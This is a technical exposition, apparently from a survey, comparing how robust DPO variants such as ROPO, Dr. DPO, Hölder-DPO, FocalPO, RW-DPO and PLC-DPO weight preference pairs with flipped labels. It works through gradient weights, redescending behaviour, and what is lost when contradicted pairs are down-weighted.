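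*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) shifts the weights in favor of contradicted pairs. Its method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the chosen response. It then trains against the least favorable probability p̂ within a set distance of q, which gives a weight of σ(−m) − (1 − p̂). p̂ is always the probability that contradicts the policy more. If q is 0.9 and p̂ can differ from it by 0.03, the method subtracts 0.07 from the weight of a contradicted pair and 0.13 from that of a pair the policy ranks as labeled. At M = 2, a flipped pair has a weight of 0.81 and a clean pair has a weight slightly below zero. This fits the method's purpose of curbing overconfidence where the preference is uncertain. With a plain yes-or-no label, q is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's.

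## Weights that fall again under strong disagreement

A cap keeps a flipped pair's weight from rising, but the ratio of that weight to a clean pair's still grows because the clean pair's weight keeps falling. With some losses, the flipped pair's weight falls again when the policy strongly contradicts the label, a behavior statisticians call redescending.

### What redescending means

Suppose nine thermometers in a room read about 20 degrees and a tenth reads 200 because of a misplaced decimal point. The average of the ten is 38, and would be higher still if the faulty reading were 2,000. A method with a bounded response limits the faulty reading's influence but never removes it. With a redescending method, a reading's influence grows while it is only slightly off, then shrinks toward zero as it becomes implausible, so the estimate ends up close to 20.

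Fujisawa and colleagues apply the idea to preferences through the influence function. They call a loss redescending if the influence of flipped pairs goes to zero as the policy's implied reward for the better response goes to infinity. In that limit, the margins of flipped pairs go to minus infinity. The definition covers only this limit, so it doesn't specify how much weight a pair gets when the policy moderately contradicts its label, or how that weight compares with a clean pair's.

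The gradient weight is the downward slope of the loss, so a redescending weight requires a loss that flattens out when the policy contradicts the label. A convex loss can't flatten there, because its slope never becomes shallower as the margin falls. Long and Servedio's theorem covers only convex losses, so it doesn't apply to the redescending losses below.

### The sigmoid loss

The simplest redescending loss is the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label, σ(−m). Its gradient weight is

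σ(m) · σ(−m)

This weight peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls toward zero equally fast on both sides, so a flipped pair and a clean pair with margins of the same size have the same weight.

A pair's sigmoid loss and its loss with the labels swapped add up to 1. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ε) · σ(−m) + ε · σ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(−m)

The flips add a constant to the expected loss and shrink the rest, but they don't change which parameters minimize it. This holds even for a very inflexible policy. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, if a model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up both feature weights can bring its clean sigmoid loss arbitrarily close to zero. The same direction is therefore also best with flipped labels, although training may not find it because the loss is not convex.

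In the one-pair model of the egg answers, the net pull is (1 − 2ε) · σ(M) · σ(−M), which is always positive, so the margin never stops growing. Liang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a fully flexible policy. At any flip rate below one half, its optimal prediction is 1 for the response the majority prefers. This removes the effect of the flips, but it also discards information about the size of the majority.

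They also argue that the sigmoid loss separates clean from flipped pairs better than DPO's. Their theorem requires the policy's predictions to be within 50 percentage points of the optimum, compared with 4 points in the earlier DPO example, but the two optima differ, so these distances aren't directly comparable. For any given policy, both losses fall as the margin rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order, and any better separation has to come from the policy produced by training with the sigmoid loss.

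### ROPO falls only part of the way

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, combines the DPO loss with α times the sigmoid loss. After rescaling to give a maximum of 1, its gradient weight is

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m))

With α = 14, the value in their main experiments, the weight peaks at a margin of −0.14. As disagreement becomes extreme, σ(m) goes to zero and the weight falls toward 4α/(1 + α)², or about 0.25. It never reaches zero because the DPO part of the loss remains. For α = 6 and α = 30, which they also tried, the limits are about 0.49 and 0.12.

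The sigmoid part gives clean and flipped pairs equal weight, so any difference between them comes from the DPO part. A flipped pair therefore gets more weight at every value of α. At α = 14, it has 1.5 times the weight of a clean pair at M = 2 and 4.6 times at M = 4, compared with 7.4 and 55 times under DPO. For large M, the ratio grows like e^M/(1 + α). With 10 percent flips and unanimous annotators, training stops at a margin of 4.8, compared with 2.2 under DPO.

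In addition to changing the loss, ROPO discards the pairs with the highest losses between rounds of training. In the main experiments, it discards the 20 percent of pairs with the highest losses. A discarded pair has no weight, so this step can remove a flipped pair, which the loss alone can't do. ROPO then has the model write new responses to the discarded prompts and pairs them with the original responses, treating the originals as better.

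### Powers of the predicted probability

Several other losses have weights of one form:

σ(m)^a · σ(−m)^b

DPO has a = 0 and b = 1, and the sigmoid loss has a = b = 1. Any positive a makes the weight redescend, since σ(m) goes to zero when the policy strongly contradicts the label. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at m = log(a/b). Dividing the weight at −M by the weight at M gives the weight ratio:

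e^(M(b − a))

A mislabeled pair gets a smaller gradient weight than a correctly labeled one only if a is greater than b, a condition that also puts the peak weight at a positive margin.

In 2018, before DPO, Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu used the extra power of σ(m) to train image classifiers on noisy labels. Their loss, generalized cross-entropy, is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability assigned to the recorded label. With p = σ(m), the weight is σ(m)^q · σ(−m), which changes from DPO's weight to the sigmoid loss's weight as q goes from 0 to 1. Statisticians published a related method, the density power divergence, in 1998. It gives less weight to observations that are unlikely under the fitted model.

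Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, arrives at the same weight by a different route. Its loss is

−β′ · log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

The average runs over the training pairs, and β′ is a new setting unrelated to DPO's β. Differentiating gives each pair a weight of

σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m) / (average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

The denominator is the same for every pair, so a = 1/β′ and b = 1, and the weight ratio is e^(−M(1/β′ − 1)). At the default β′ = 1, the ratio is 1, as with the sigmoid loss. The full-dataset loss is then −log(1 − L), where L is the average sigmoid loss, so it has the same minimizers as L. Lowering β′ to 0.5 gives flipped pairs less weight than clean ones, and raising it to 2 gives them more.

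Dr. DPO is named for distributionally robust training, which usually uses the reweighting of the data that makes the loss largest. Its formula instead uses the reweighting that makes the log-likelihood largest, with a penalty for moving far from equal weights. This favors pairs whose labels are already likely under the policy. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a clean pair whose log-likelihood is −0.1 and a flipped pair whose log-likelihood is −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the two pairs' multipliers are about 2 and 0. With the default β′ = 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58, and multiplying by σ(−m) then gives the flipped pair 2.7 times the clean pair's weight. At this default, a clean and a flipped pair get equal weight when their margins are the same size, but a pair with a small negative margin can still outweigh one with a large positive margin.

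### Hölder-DPO as implemented

Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO specifically to redescend. It starts from the density power divergence, and the loss in their code is the average over training pairs of

−(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1 + γ)

where γ is a positive setting, 2 by default. The derivative of the left-hand term contributes γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m) to the weight, and the right-hand term takes away a fraction σ(m) of that. The result is

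γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)²

In the notation above, a = γ and b = 2. The peak is at log(γ/2). The weight ratio is e^(−M(γ − 2)), so clean and flipped pairs of the same margin size have equal weight when γ = 2.

The formula in the influence theorem has only one factor of σ(−m). In the theory, the right-hand term of the loss is a sum over everything the model could have observed, so flipping labels in the dataset doesn't change it directly. The code estimates that sum from the recorded pairs, including the flipped ones, which adds a second factor. At γ = 2, the theorem's formula, read as a gradient weight, would give a flipped pair 1/e^M the weight of a clean one, while the loss used in training gives them equal weight. Both formulas go to zero under extreme disagreement.

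### FocalPO

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reduce the weight of contradicted pairs for a reason other than label errors. They start from Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks against the label, and conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the policy can already rank. Their model is focal loss, a method from computer vision that multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ to emphasize hard examples. FocalPO reverses the emphasis by using p^γ:

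loss = −σ(m)^γ · log σ(m)

Its gradient weight is

σ(m)^γ · σ(−m) · (1 + γ · log σ(m))

They first considered a factor of (1 − p)^(−γ), but report that it often produced undefined gradients. With that factor, the weight would still approach 1 under extreme disagreement, so the weight falls again only because of the replacement, which they call an approximation.

The FocalPO paper describes the weight as highest for margins close to zero, but at γ = 0.05, the value used in the paper, the formula puts the peak at about −2.2. A flipped pair still has 36 times the weight of a clean one at M = 4. The weight reaches zero near m = −20, then becomes slightly negative before approaching zero again. In one of the paper's two main runs, β was 0.01, so even a margin of −2.2 would require a difference of 220 between the log-ratios. FocalPO's formula therefore does make the weight fall again under strong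 disagreement, but the weight stays close to DPO's over the margins that such a run is likely to reach.

### Building the flip rate into the likelihood

The flip rate can also produce a redescending weight without any special robust loss. If a developer knows that a fraction ε of labels are flipped, the probability of seeing the recorded label is (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m). Luo and colleagues point out that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of this probability, and that rDPO corrects for the same flip rate in a different way. Differentiating the exact negative log-likelihood gives a weight of

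(1 − 2ε) · σ(m) · σ(−m) / ((1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m))

When the policy is confident and the label contradicts it, a flip becomes the most likely explanation. The label then provides little information about the policy, and its weight falls toward zero. With 10 percent flips, the weight peaks at a margin of −1.1. The ratio of the weight at −M to the weight at M grows with M but stays below (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here. The margin therefore grows without limit when annotators are unanimous, as it does with clean labels, but settles at their true reward difference when they disagree.

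### The weights compared

The table divides each weight by its value at a margin of zero, where every pair starts, to remove constant factors. The last column again uses the one-pair model with unanimous annotators and a 10 percent flip rate.

| Loss | m = 4 | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −2 | m = −4 | Margin at peak | Weight ratio at M = 4 | Margin where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
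| DPO | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.96 | No peak | 55 | 2.2 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.38 | −2.2 | 36 | 2.5 |
| Known flip rate, ε = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.31 | −1.1 | 7.7 | None |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.31 | −0.14 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.37 | −0.69 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Sigmoid loss; Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 | None |
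| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.69 | 0.02 | None |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | −0.69 | 55 | 2.2 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | None |

Under extreme disagreement, the values in this table approach 2 for DPO, 0.25 for ROPO and zero for all the others. Any protection against flipped pairs develops only once the policy has learned enough to disagree with the wrong labels.

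The curves differ in how much of the total weight they give flipped pairs during training. At M = 2 with 10 percent flips, flipped pairs get 45 percent of the weight under DPO, 40 percent under FocalPO, 14 percent under ROPO and 1.5 percent under Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.5. Under the sigmoid loss they get 10 percent, which matches their share of the data.

### Does Dr. DPO redescend?

Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that do not redescend, and claim that Hölder-DPO is the first that provably does. But the weight of a single flipped pair under Dr. DPO does go to zero. This conflict comes from the weight's denominator.

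In the gradient that Wu and colleagues derive, the denominator of each pair's weight is the average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over the whole training set. If the margin m of one flipped pair falls toward minus infinity, its numerator goes to zero while the clean pairs keep the denominator well above zero, so the flipped pair's weight goes to zero.

The proof by Fujisawa and colleagues starts from this gradient, with the average taken over the whole contaminated dataset. But their formula for the influence function divides by an average over the flipped pairs only. With that denominator, the multipliers of the flipped pairs always average exactly 1, however low the probability the policy assigns to their labels. The numerator and denominator shrink together, leaving DPO's weight, which approaches 1.

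In the influence function, however, the share of flipped pairs goes to zero, so the average over the whole dataset becomes the average over clean pairs. The influence of the flipped pairs is then proportional to

E[σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m) · ∇m] / (average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over clean pairs)

where E averages over flipped pairs. The denominator also changes slightly when flipped pairs enter the data, but this has no first-order effect because the clean gradient is already zero at the optimum. If the direction vectors are bounded and the clean pairs keep the curvature away from zero, the influence goes to zero. So Dr. DPO does redescend under the definition that Fujisawa and colleagues themselves use.

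Their result would be correct if every pair in the average were flipped. This can happen when code computes the average over a small batch. With a batch of one, the denominator cancels the multiplier and Dr. DPO becomes ordinary DPO. In their dialogue experiments, Fujisawa and colleagues used batches of four and accumulated the gradients of eight batches before each update. If the code computes Dr. DPO's average separately in each batch of four, the denominator is smaller in batches with more flipped pairs, which raises the weights of the pairs in those batches. With 10 percent flips, M = 4 and β′ = 1, a flipped pair then has on average 1.4 times the weight of a clean one instead of the same weight. This weakens the protection only slightly, since the ratio under DPO is 55.

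### A redescending weight can still favor flipped pairs

At γ = 1, Hölder-DPO redescends, and a flipped pair at a margin of −4 has only 14 percent of its starting weight. But a clean pair at a margin of 4 has only 0.25 percent. At margins of −M and M, the flipped pair's weight is still e^M times the clean pair's, as it is under DPO.

The loss at γ = 1 is, up to a constant, the squared prediction error (1 − σ(m))². In the one-pair model it gives the same fitted margin as DPO, whether or not the annotators agree, because that margin depends only on the weight ratio. One more contradicting label therefore lowers the fitted margin by the same amount under either loss, about 0.056 with 1,000 labels and a true margin of 4. The redescending weight reduces the extra label's gradient, but it reduces the curvature by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

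A redescending weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair's influence also redescends. The influence goes to zero only if other pairs supply enough curvature, as the Hölder-DPO theorem assumes. In real training, whether they do depends on how far the policy can adjust its margin on one pair without changing its margins on others.

A loss that settles at the true log-odds for every possible split among annotators must have a weight ratio of e^M. A loss that gives flipped pairs less relative weight than this can't have that property, unless it uses outside information such as a known flip rate. Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 lacks the property because of how the code estimates the right-hand term. For a label with two possible values, a more natural estimate would add σ(m)^(1 + γ) and σ(−m)^(1 + γ), one for each value. The resulting weight would fall again under strong disagreement at every positive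 γ, but its ratio would always be e^M.

### Reversing the pull of a label

All the curves in the table are functions of the raw margin, so they differ little when a small β keeps most margins close to zero. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO compare each margin with the spread of margins across the data, so they can identify suspicious pairs when all the margins are small. They can also reverse a pair's gradient, which trains the policy toward the response labeled as rejected.

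RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, estimates the reliability w of each label during training. The pair's gradient weight is

(2w − 1) · σ(m) · σ(−m) / (w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m))

This is the formula for a known flip rate, with a separate rate, 1 − w, for each pair. The weight equals DPO's at w = 1 and zero at w = ½. Below ½ it is negative, so the pair pushes the policy the other way. At w = 0 it is −σ(m), exactly what DPO would give with the label corrected. For a flipped pair at a margin of −3, this pushes the policy in the right direction with a weight of magnitude 0.05, the same as for a clean pair at a margin of +3.

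The method starts with an ordinary DPO fit and sets every w to 1. It then alternates between updating the reliabilities and training the policy. To update a pair's reliability, it divides the margin by s, a measure of the spread of all margins based on their median, and computes an agreement score, g = tanh(m/(2s)), which lies between −1 and 1. If g is zero or positive, w becomes 1. If g is negative, the update is

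w_new = min(1, k(1 + |g|) / (2|g|(1 + k)))

k = max(0, λ + (log w_old)/a)

Here k is the penalty for lowering the reliability w a little further, and the constants λ and a set how large k is at the start and how quickly it falls. R3M, the capping method in the previous section, applies the same penalty to every unit of correction. In RW-DPO, the penalty falls as a pair becomes less trusted and reaches zero once w is low enough, at which point the formula gives w_new = 0. A strongly contradicted label can therefore be reversed completely with a finite total penalty.

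Luo and colleagues set the constants λ and a using two numbers that are easier to interpret, a cut and a saturation level. The cut is how far below zero a margin must be, in units of s, before the first update lowers w. The saturation level is the reliability at which the penalty reaches zero. In the setting they use to recover flips, the cut is 1 and the saturation level is 0.3, so λ is 1.72 and a is 0.70. If a pair's margin stays at −3 times s, successive updates give reliabilities of 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24 and 0. The pull reverses at the third value, which is just under one half. In a real run, the margin would change between updates as the policy trains.

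For their language model, Luo and colleagues used a cut of 0.85 and a much lower saturation level of 0.005. With these settings, repeated updates leave w above 0.54 however strongly the policy contradicts the label, so the method only reduces the weight. If s is 1 and a flipped pair has a margin of −2, the first update lowers w to 0.66 and the gradient weight from 0.88 to 0.09, below the 0.12 of a clean pair with a margin of 2. They considered this caution appropriate because flips were harder to identify from the language model's margins than from those in their simulations.

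PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, has separate losses for clean, flipped and tied pairs. To mix them, the method subtracts the running average from the margin, divides by a running standard deviation, and turns this score into three shares, q_clean, q_flip and q_tie, which add up to 1. A very negative score puts most of the weight on q_flip. A correction strength C, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero during the warm-up, determines how much of the ordinary DPO loss this mixture replaces.

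The tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which penalizes a large margin in either direction. When m is negative, this is identical to the DPO loss, so only the reversed loss changes the pair's pull. Differentiating the full mixture gives a weight of

σ(−m) − C · q_flip when m is negative

σ(−m) − C · (q_flip + q_tie) when m is positive

PLC-DPO therefore lowers DPO's weight by a different amount for each pair, whereas cDPO lowers every weight by the same amount. Reversing a contradicted pair requires C · q_flip to exceed σ(−m), which is above one half for any such pair. If C · q_flip is 0.6, a pair at a margin of −0.2 gets a weight of −0.05, so its gradient reverses. A pair at −2 keeps a weight of 0.28 in the wrong direction. Reversal is thus easiest when raw margins are small but a pair stands out from the rest, as can happen with a small β. In Cho and colleagues' stability tests, the average correction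 strength over a full run was 0.286, too low to reverse a typical contradicted pair.

Subtracting the running average can also give a large q_flip to a pair whose label the policy agrees with. Once training has made most margins positive, a small positive margin can fall below the average. RW-DPO avoids this by dividing by the spread without subtracting an average, so it never lowers the reliability of a label when the margin is positive.

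## What is lost when contradicted pairs are down-weighted

When a policy strongly contradicts a label, either one may be wrong. A redescending weight depends only on the margin, so it shrinks in both cases. The harm depends on how many correct pairs lose weight along with the flipped ones, and on what the policy would have learned from those correct pairs.

### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove that any rule for judging a single label has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true reward difference between the two answers. This minimum is 27 percent at a difference of 1, 12 percent at 2 and 2 percent at 4. The best rule trusts a label only when it favors the better answer, so it wrongly distrusts the label whenever the annotator sincerely preferred the worse one.

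Real flip rates are probably well below one half, so a label deserves some trust even when it favors the worse answer. With 10 percent flips, most such labels are errors only if |d| exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. The table extends the earlier count of 1,000 labels for the egg answers, where the true difference was 2, to a weaker and a stronger preference:

| True difference | Labels for the worse answer | Of these, flipped | Of these, correctly recorded | Share flipped |
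|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 73 | 242 | 23% |
| 2 | 195 | 88 | 107 | 45% |
| 4 | 114 | 98 | 16 | 86% |

At a difference of 1, discarding every label that favors the worse answer would remove more than three correct labels for each flipped one. It would also keep 27 flipped labels, which favor the better answer because the annotator had preferred the worse one.

Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than judging one label. The log n requirement mentioned earlier comes from adding up the error probabilities over all n pairs. If every true difference is at least (1 + c) · log n for a fixed c > 0, each judgment fails with probability below 1/n^(1+c), and the chance of any failure shrinks to zero as n grows. If a fixed share of the pairs has differences below some limit, the chance of judging them all correctly shrinks to zero. With 6,000 pairs at |d| = 4 and equal odds of a flip,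 that chance is less than 10^−47. Training doesn't require finding every flip, but any method that acts on individual labels will make mistakes on pairs with weak preferences.

A policy in training also has to rely on its own margins, since it doesn't know d. Liang and colleagues derive how accurate its predictions must be. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer the better answer in each of two pairs, one clean and one flipped, and the flip rate is ε. At DPO's optimum, the policy gives the clean label a higher probability than the flipped one, by (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). If each prediction can be off by up to δ in the unfavorable direction, the clean pair is certain to have the lower loss only if

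δ < (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1) / 2

With 30 percent of labels flipped and 60 percent agreement among annotators, this gives the 4 percentage points mentioned earlier. It is a worst-case guarantee, so a less accurate policy may still sort many pairs correctly. But the allowance shrinks to zero as annotators approach an even split.

### Correct pairs with large negative margins

Every margin starts at zero, so a correctly labeled pair gets a large negative margin only after training on other pairs has shifted the policy toward its rejected response. If most of the data favor fuller answers, for example, the policy may come to prefer them even when a prompt asks for a single number. The few pairs that favor a short answer to such prompts then have negative margins, just as mislabeled pairs do. At a margin of −4, DPO gives them a gradient weight of 0.98, while the sigmoid loss gives them 0.018.

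A correctly labeled pair with a negative margin takes much longer to recover under the sigmoid loss than under DPO. Suppose each pair's margin changes independently of the others and grows at a speed equal to the pair's weight. We double the sigmoid loss's weight so that both losses give a weight of 0.5 at a margin of 0. Raising the margin from −4 to 0 then takes 5 units of time under DPO and 31 under the sigmoid loss. Starting from −6, it takes 7 and 208. The time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the negative margin under DPO but exponentially under the sigmoid loss, so a correct pair whose margin becomes negative enough has almost no effect on the rest of a run.

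In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no explicit gradient signal for good responses that never appear in the comparisons. A pair with a weight near zero contributes almost as little to training as a missing one.

ROPO's loss limits this drawback by keeping about a quarter of its maximum weight even under extreme disagreement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's more aggressive weighting may be useful on clean data, which they consider rare. They also acknowledge a drawback of ROPO's filtering step, which discards the pairs with the highest losses. For instance, it could remove a prompt written to counter occupational discrimination because the pair was mislabeled. Pairing the prompt with a new response returns it to the training data but does not restore the original comparison.

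### Dependence on the starting policy

DPO's loss is convex in the margin. In a model whose margins are linear in its parameters, gradient descent therefore reaches the same lowest loss from any starting point. A redescending loss can have several local minima, and the starting point then determines which labels the model fits.

A small example has one parameter θ, which multiplies the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected answer. In six pairs the chosen answer is one unit longer, and in four pairs it is three units shorter, so the margins are θ and −3θ. Under DPO, θ converges to −0.30 from any starting point. Under the sigmoid loss, the result depends on the starting point. If θ starts at zero, it converges to −0.63, and the model contradicts the six pairs. If it starts at 1, it grows without limit, and the model contradicts the four pairs instead. The total loss approaches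 4 as θ grows, compared with 4.4 at −0.63, but gradient descent from zero never reaches this lower loss.

Ordinary training starts with every margin at zero, so the early steps determine which valley the policy enters. The order of the data can matter too, because if a run sees many of the six pairs first, θ may pass 0.63 before the other four pull it back. After that, their pull is too weak to reverse the trend. DPO's loss isn't convex in a language model's parameters either, but it always gives a contradicted pair a weight above 0.5.

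RW-DPO, the method that estimates each label's reliability, starts from an ordinary DPO fit for two reasons. First, at zero margins the policy contradicts no labels, so the method has no basis for changing any reliability estimate. Second, by the symmetry mentioned earlier, reversing every label and every reliability estimate leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Only the method's penalty on reversed labels distinguishes the two solutions. In the setting that Luo and colleagues use to recover flips, the penalty is about 1.03 for each fully reversed label. With 1,000 labels of which 100 are flipped, the total penalty is 103 for correcting only the flips and 931 for reversing the other 900. But the algorithm improves its current solution step by step and may never reach the one with the smaller penalty. DPO treats every label as correct, so its fit starts the method closer to the solution that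 keeps most of the recorded labels.

For their language model, Luo and colleagues replaced the full DPO fit with a short warm-up, the first 43 of 621 updates. They expect DPO to find the right direction in a linear model if flips are random and the features are distributed symmetrically in all directions, because such flips shrink the fitted coefficients without changing their direction. Flips that depend on the responses can change it, as in the earlier example about answer length. If annotators err exactly where a wrong ranking rule disagrees with the right one, the labels pull DPO toward the wrong rule, and RW-DPO stays near it. Luo and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that further rounds would repair a poor start, because its bound on the directional error more than triples with each round.

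Even without flipped labels, chance can make it unclear whether to trust the labels or the starting policy. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study datasets with few comparisons for some responses. If a poor response wins its only comparison by luck, DPO makes it more likely. DPO also lowers the probability of a good response that loses by luck, though the initial model already favored it. For each case, they construct a problem with three possible responses in which DPO has at least about a 10 percent chance of ending well below the best policy, however large the dataset. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall exceeds 0.15 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

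Rashidinejad and Tian address the second problem by adjusting the labels during training so that the gradients of untrustworthy pairs fade. This helps preserve what the initial model does well, but it would be a mistake when the initial model is wrong and the rare label is right. Their full method lets developers reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other.

### Losing the strength of a preference

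DPO's margin for a pair settles at a value that reflects how strongly annotators prefer one answer. The sigmoid loss has no such balance point, so the optimal prediction that Liang and colleagues derive is 1 whether annotators split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

In a finite run, a larger majority still produces a larger margin, but its size depends mainly on how long training lasts. With the doubled weight used above, a pair with 60 percent agreement reaches a margin of 2.7 after 50 units of time, and a pair with 95 percent agreement reaches 4.4. After 500 units, the margins are 5.2 and 6.8. Under DPO, they would settle at 0.4 and 2.9.

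The missing balance point also weakens the role of β. In an earlier example, the reference model's log-probability was 15 higher for the worse response, so at β = 0.1 the policy needed a margin of 1.5 to rank the better response higher. With a 60 percent majority, the DPO loss is minimized at a margin of only 0.4, so the policy would keep the reference's order. Under the sigmoid loss, the same majority would eventually lead the policy to reverse that order.

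Discarding or discounting contradicting labels exaggerates preferences in a similar way. Under DPO, multiplying the weight of every contradicting label by a fraction k raises the fitted margin by log(1/k). In the version of the egg example where 119 of 1,000 annotators sincerely preferred the short answer, halving their labels' weight would raise the margin from 2 to 2.7. Down-weighting thus suppresses sincere minority preferences along with errors. Training on pairs alone also has a more basic limit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when users fall into at least two types, no method can learn the ranking by average reward across users without information about the annotators. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in ROPO partly because its softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

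Even a method that treats each label separately has trouble recovering the strength of preferences. Luo and colleagues explain that clear-cut pairs show which answer is better but give little information about how much better, because nearly all their labels agree. That information comes from close calls, where a flipped label looks the same as a sincere minority choice. Flipped labels on close calls therefore bias any method's estimate of preference strength.

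Their simulations also measure how much accuracy robust methods lose when no labels are flipped. The error is the distance between the fitted and true parameters, divided by the size of the true ones. It was 0.16 for DPO and only slightly higher, 0.18, for RW-DPO. It was 0.31 for a likelihood that assumes some labels are flipped and 0.72 for a method that discards the least likely comparisons.

### Cut-offs and the scale of the margins

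How much the sigmoid loss down-weights a contradicted pair depends on β. Suppose training has moved a pair's two log-ratios 20 apart in the direction opposite to its label. The pair keeps 99 percent of its starting weight at β = 0.01, 42 percent at β = 0.1 and 0.02 percent at β = 0.5. The same loss can therefore barely down-weight the pair in one run and nearly remove it in another, unless the policy moves less when β is larger.

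Margins also grow during training, so a fixed cut-off affects more and more pairs. According to Luo and colleagues, lowering the weight of contradicted pairs makes the margins grow further when the policy trains again, which pushes still more pairs past the cut-off. RW-DPO avoids this by dividing each margin by the spread of all margins, which also cancels β.

Even in a clean dataset, some correct pairs will fall below a relative cut-off. The best cut-off also depends on the flip rate. In the simulations with 10 percent random flips, RW-DPO's error was 0.24 with a cut-off of 1.25 and 0.41 with a cut-off of 0.85, which was worse than plain DPO's 0.36. With 30 percent flips, the lower cut-off did better, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.62 for the higher one. Luo and colleagues could use clean validation labels to choose a cut-off in their simulations, but a developer who has only noisy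 preference data can't.

### Does DPO learn from hard pairs anyway?

Down-weighting contradicted pairs would lose less if DPO learned little from them anyway. FocalPO is based on this argument, which draws on Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO seldom corrects wrongly ranked pairs.

However, "wrongly ranked" here means that the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability, and such a pair can still have a positive margin and therefore a small weight. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, margins kept rising on pairs that stayed wrongly ranked, so the gradient moved the policy toward the labels but shrank before the order changed. This is a reason to keep more weight on some pairs with positive margins, but it doesn't show that weight on pairs with negative margins is wasted.

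Chen and colleagues also report a result that better supports the skeptics, because it shows that learning more of the preference pairs doesn't always lead to better answers. They followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through an epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 500 training prompts. At first, the model ranked more pairs correctly and won more comparisons. Later, its ranking kept improving but its win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling.

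The FocalPO paper, by Liu and colleagues, tests the value of hard pairs by raising and lowering their weight. Giving contradicted pairs more weight led to worse results than DPO, while FocalPO, which gives them less, did better. FocalPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2 to 54.7 percent with Llama-3-Instruct, and from 20.6 to 22.5 percent with a Mistral model.

The two changes differed greatly in size, though. At a margin size of 2, the version that emphasizes contradicted pairs gives them about 36 times the weight of pairs the policy ranks as labeled, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. Its failure shows that a loss can emphasize contradicted pairs too much, but DPO's level of emphasis could still be about right. FocalPO, by contrast, stays close to DPO over the margins that the Mistral run is likely to reach. At a margin of −0.5, its weight relative to its starting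 value is only 3 percent below DPO's. In their comparison, Liu and colleagues also gave both modified versions the same learning rate but ran DPO with its official settings, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

The strongest evidence against hard pairs comes from the work on difficult examples by Gao and colleagues, who used the loss ranking described earlier to keep only the easier half of UltraFeedback. Training on this half raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate from 15.1 to 27.1 percent and a Llama model's from 18.2 to 24.9 percent. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them from easiest to hardest, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

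As far as Gao and colleagues could tell, label errors explain only a small part of this improvement. When they used a separate reward model to find and reverse suspicious labels, win rates rose by less than one percentage point. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch prevented the harm from hard pairs. They conclude that these pairs are too difficult for the model to learn. If so, down-weighting contradicted pairs could improve a policy even when every label is right.

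The same work also contains the most direct evidence that some hard pairs help. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, adding pairs in order of difficulty. A curve fitted to the results peaked at 64 percent of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and at 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model, so the larger model could benefit from harder pairs than the smaller one could. In a separate test, training on too small a selection of easy pairs also gave poor results. The useful hard pairs had higher losses, and so lower margins, than the easier ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether their margins were negative.

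If this trend continues, down-weighting correct but difficult pairs will hurt larger models more. But a larger model may also learn more of the correct pairs, so a higher share of the pairs it still contradicts would be mislabeled. The best weighting could therefore shift in either direction as models grow. Gao and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained less when its training pairs were ordered by a 3-billion-parameter model's losses than when they were ordered by its own, so difficulty depends partly on the model being trained.

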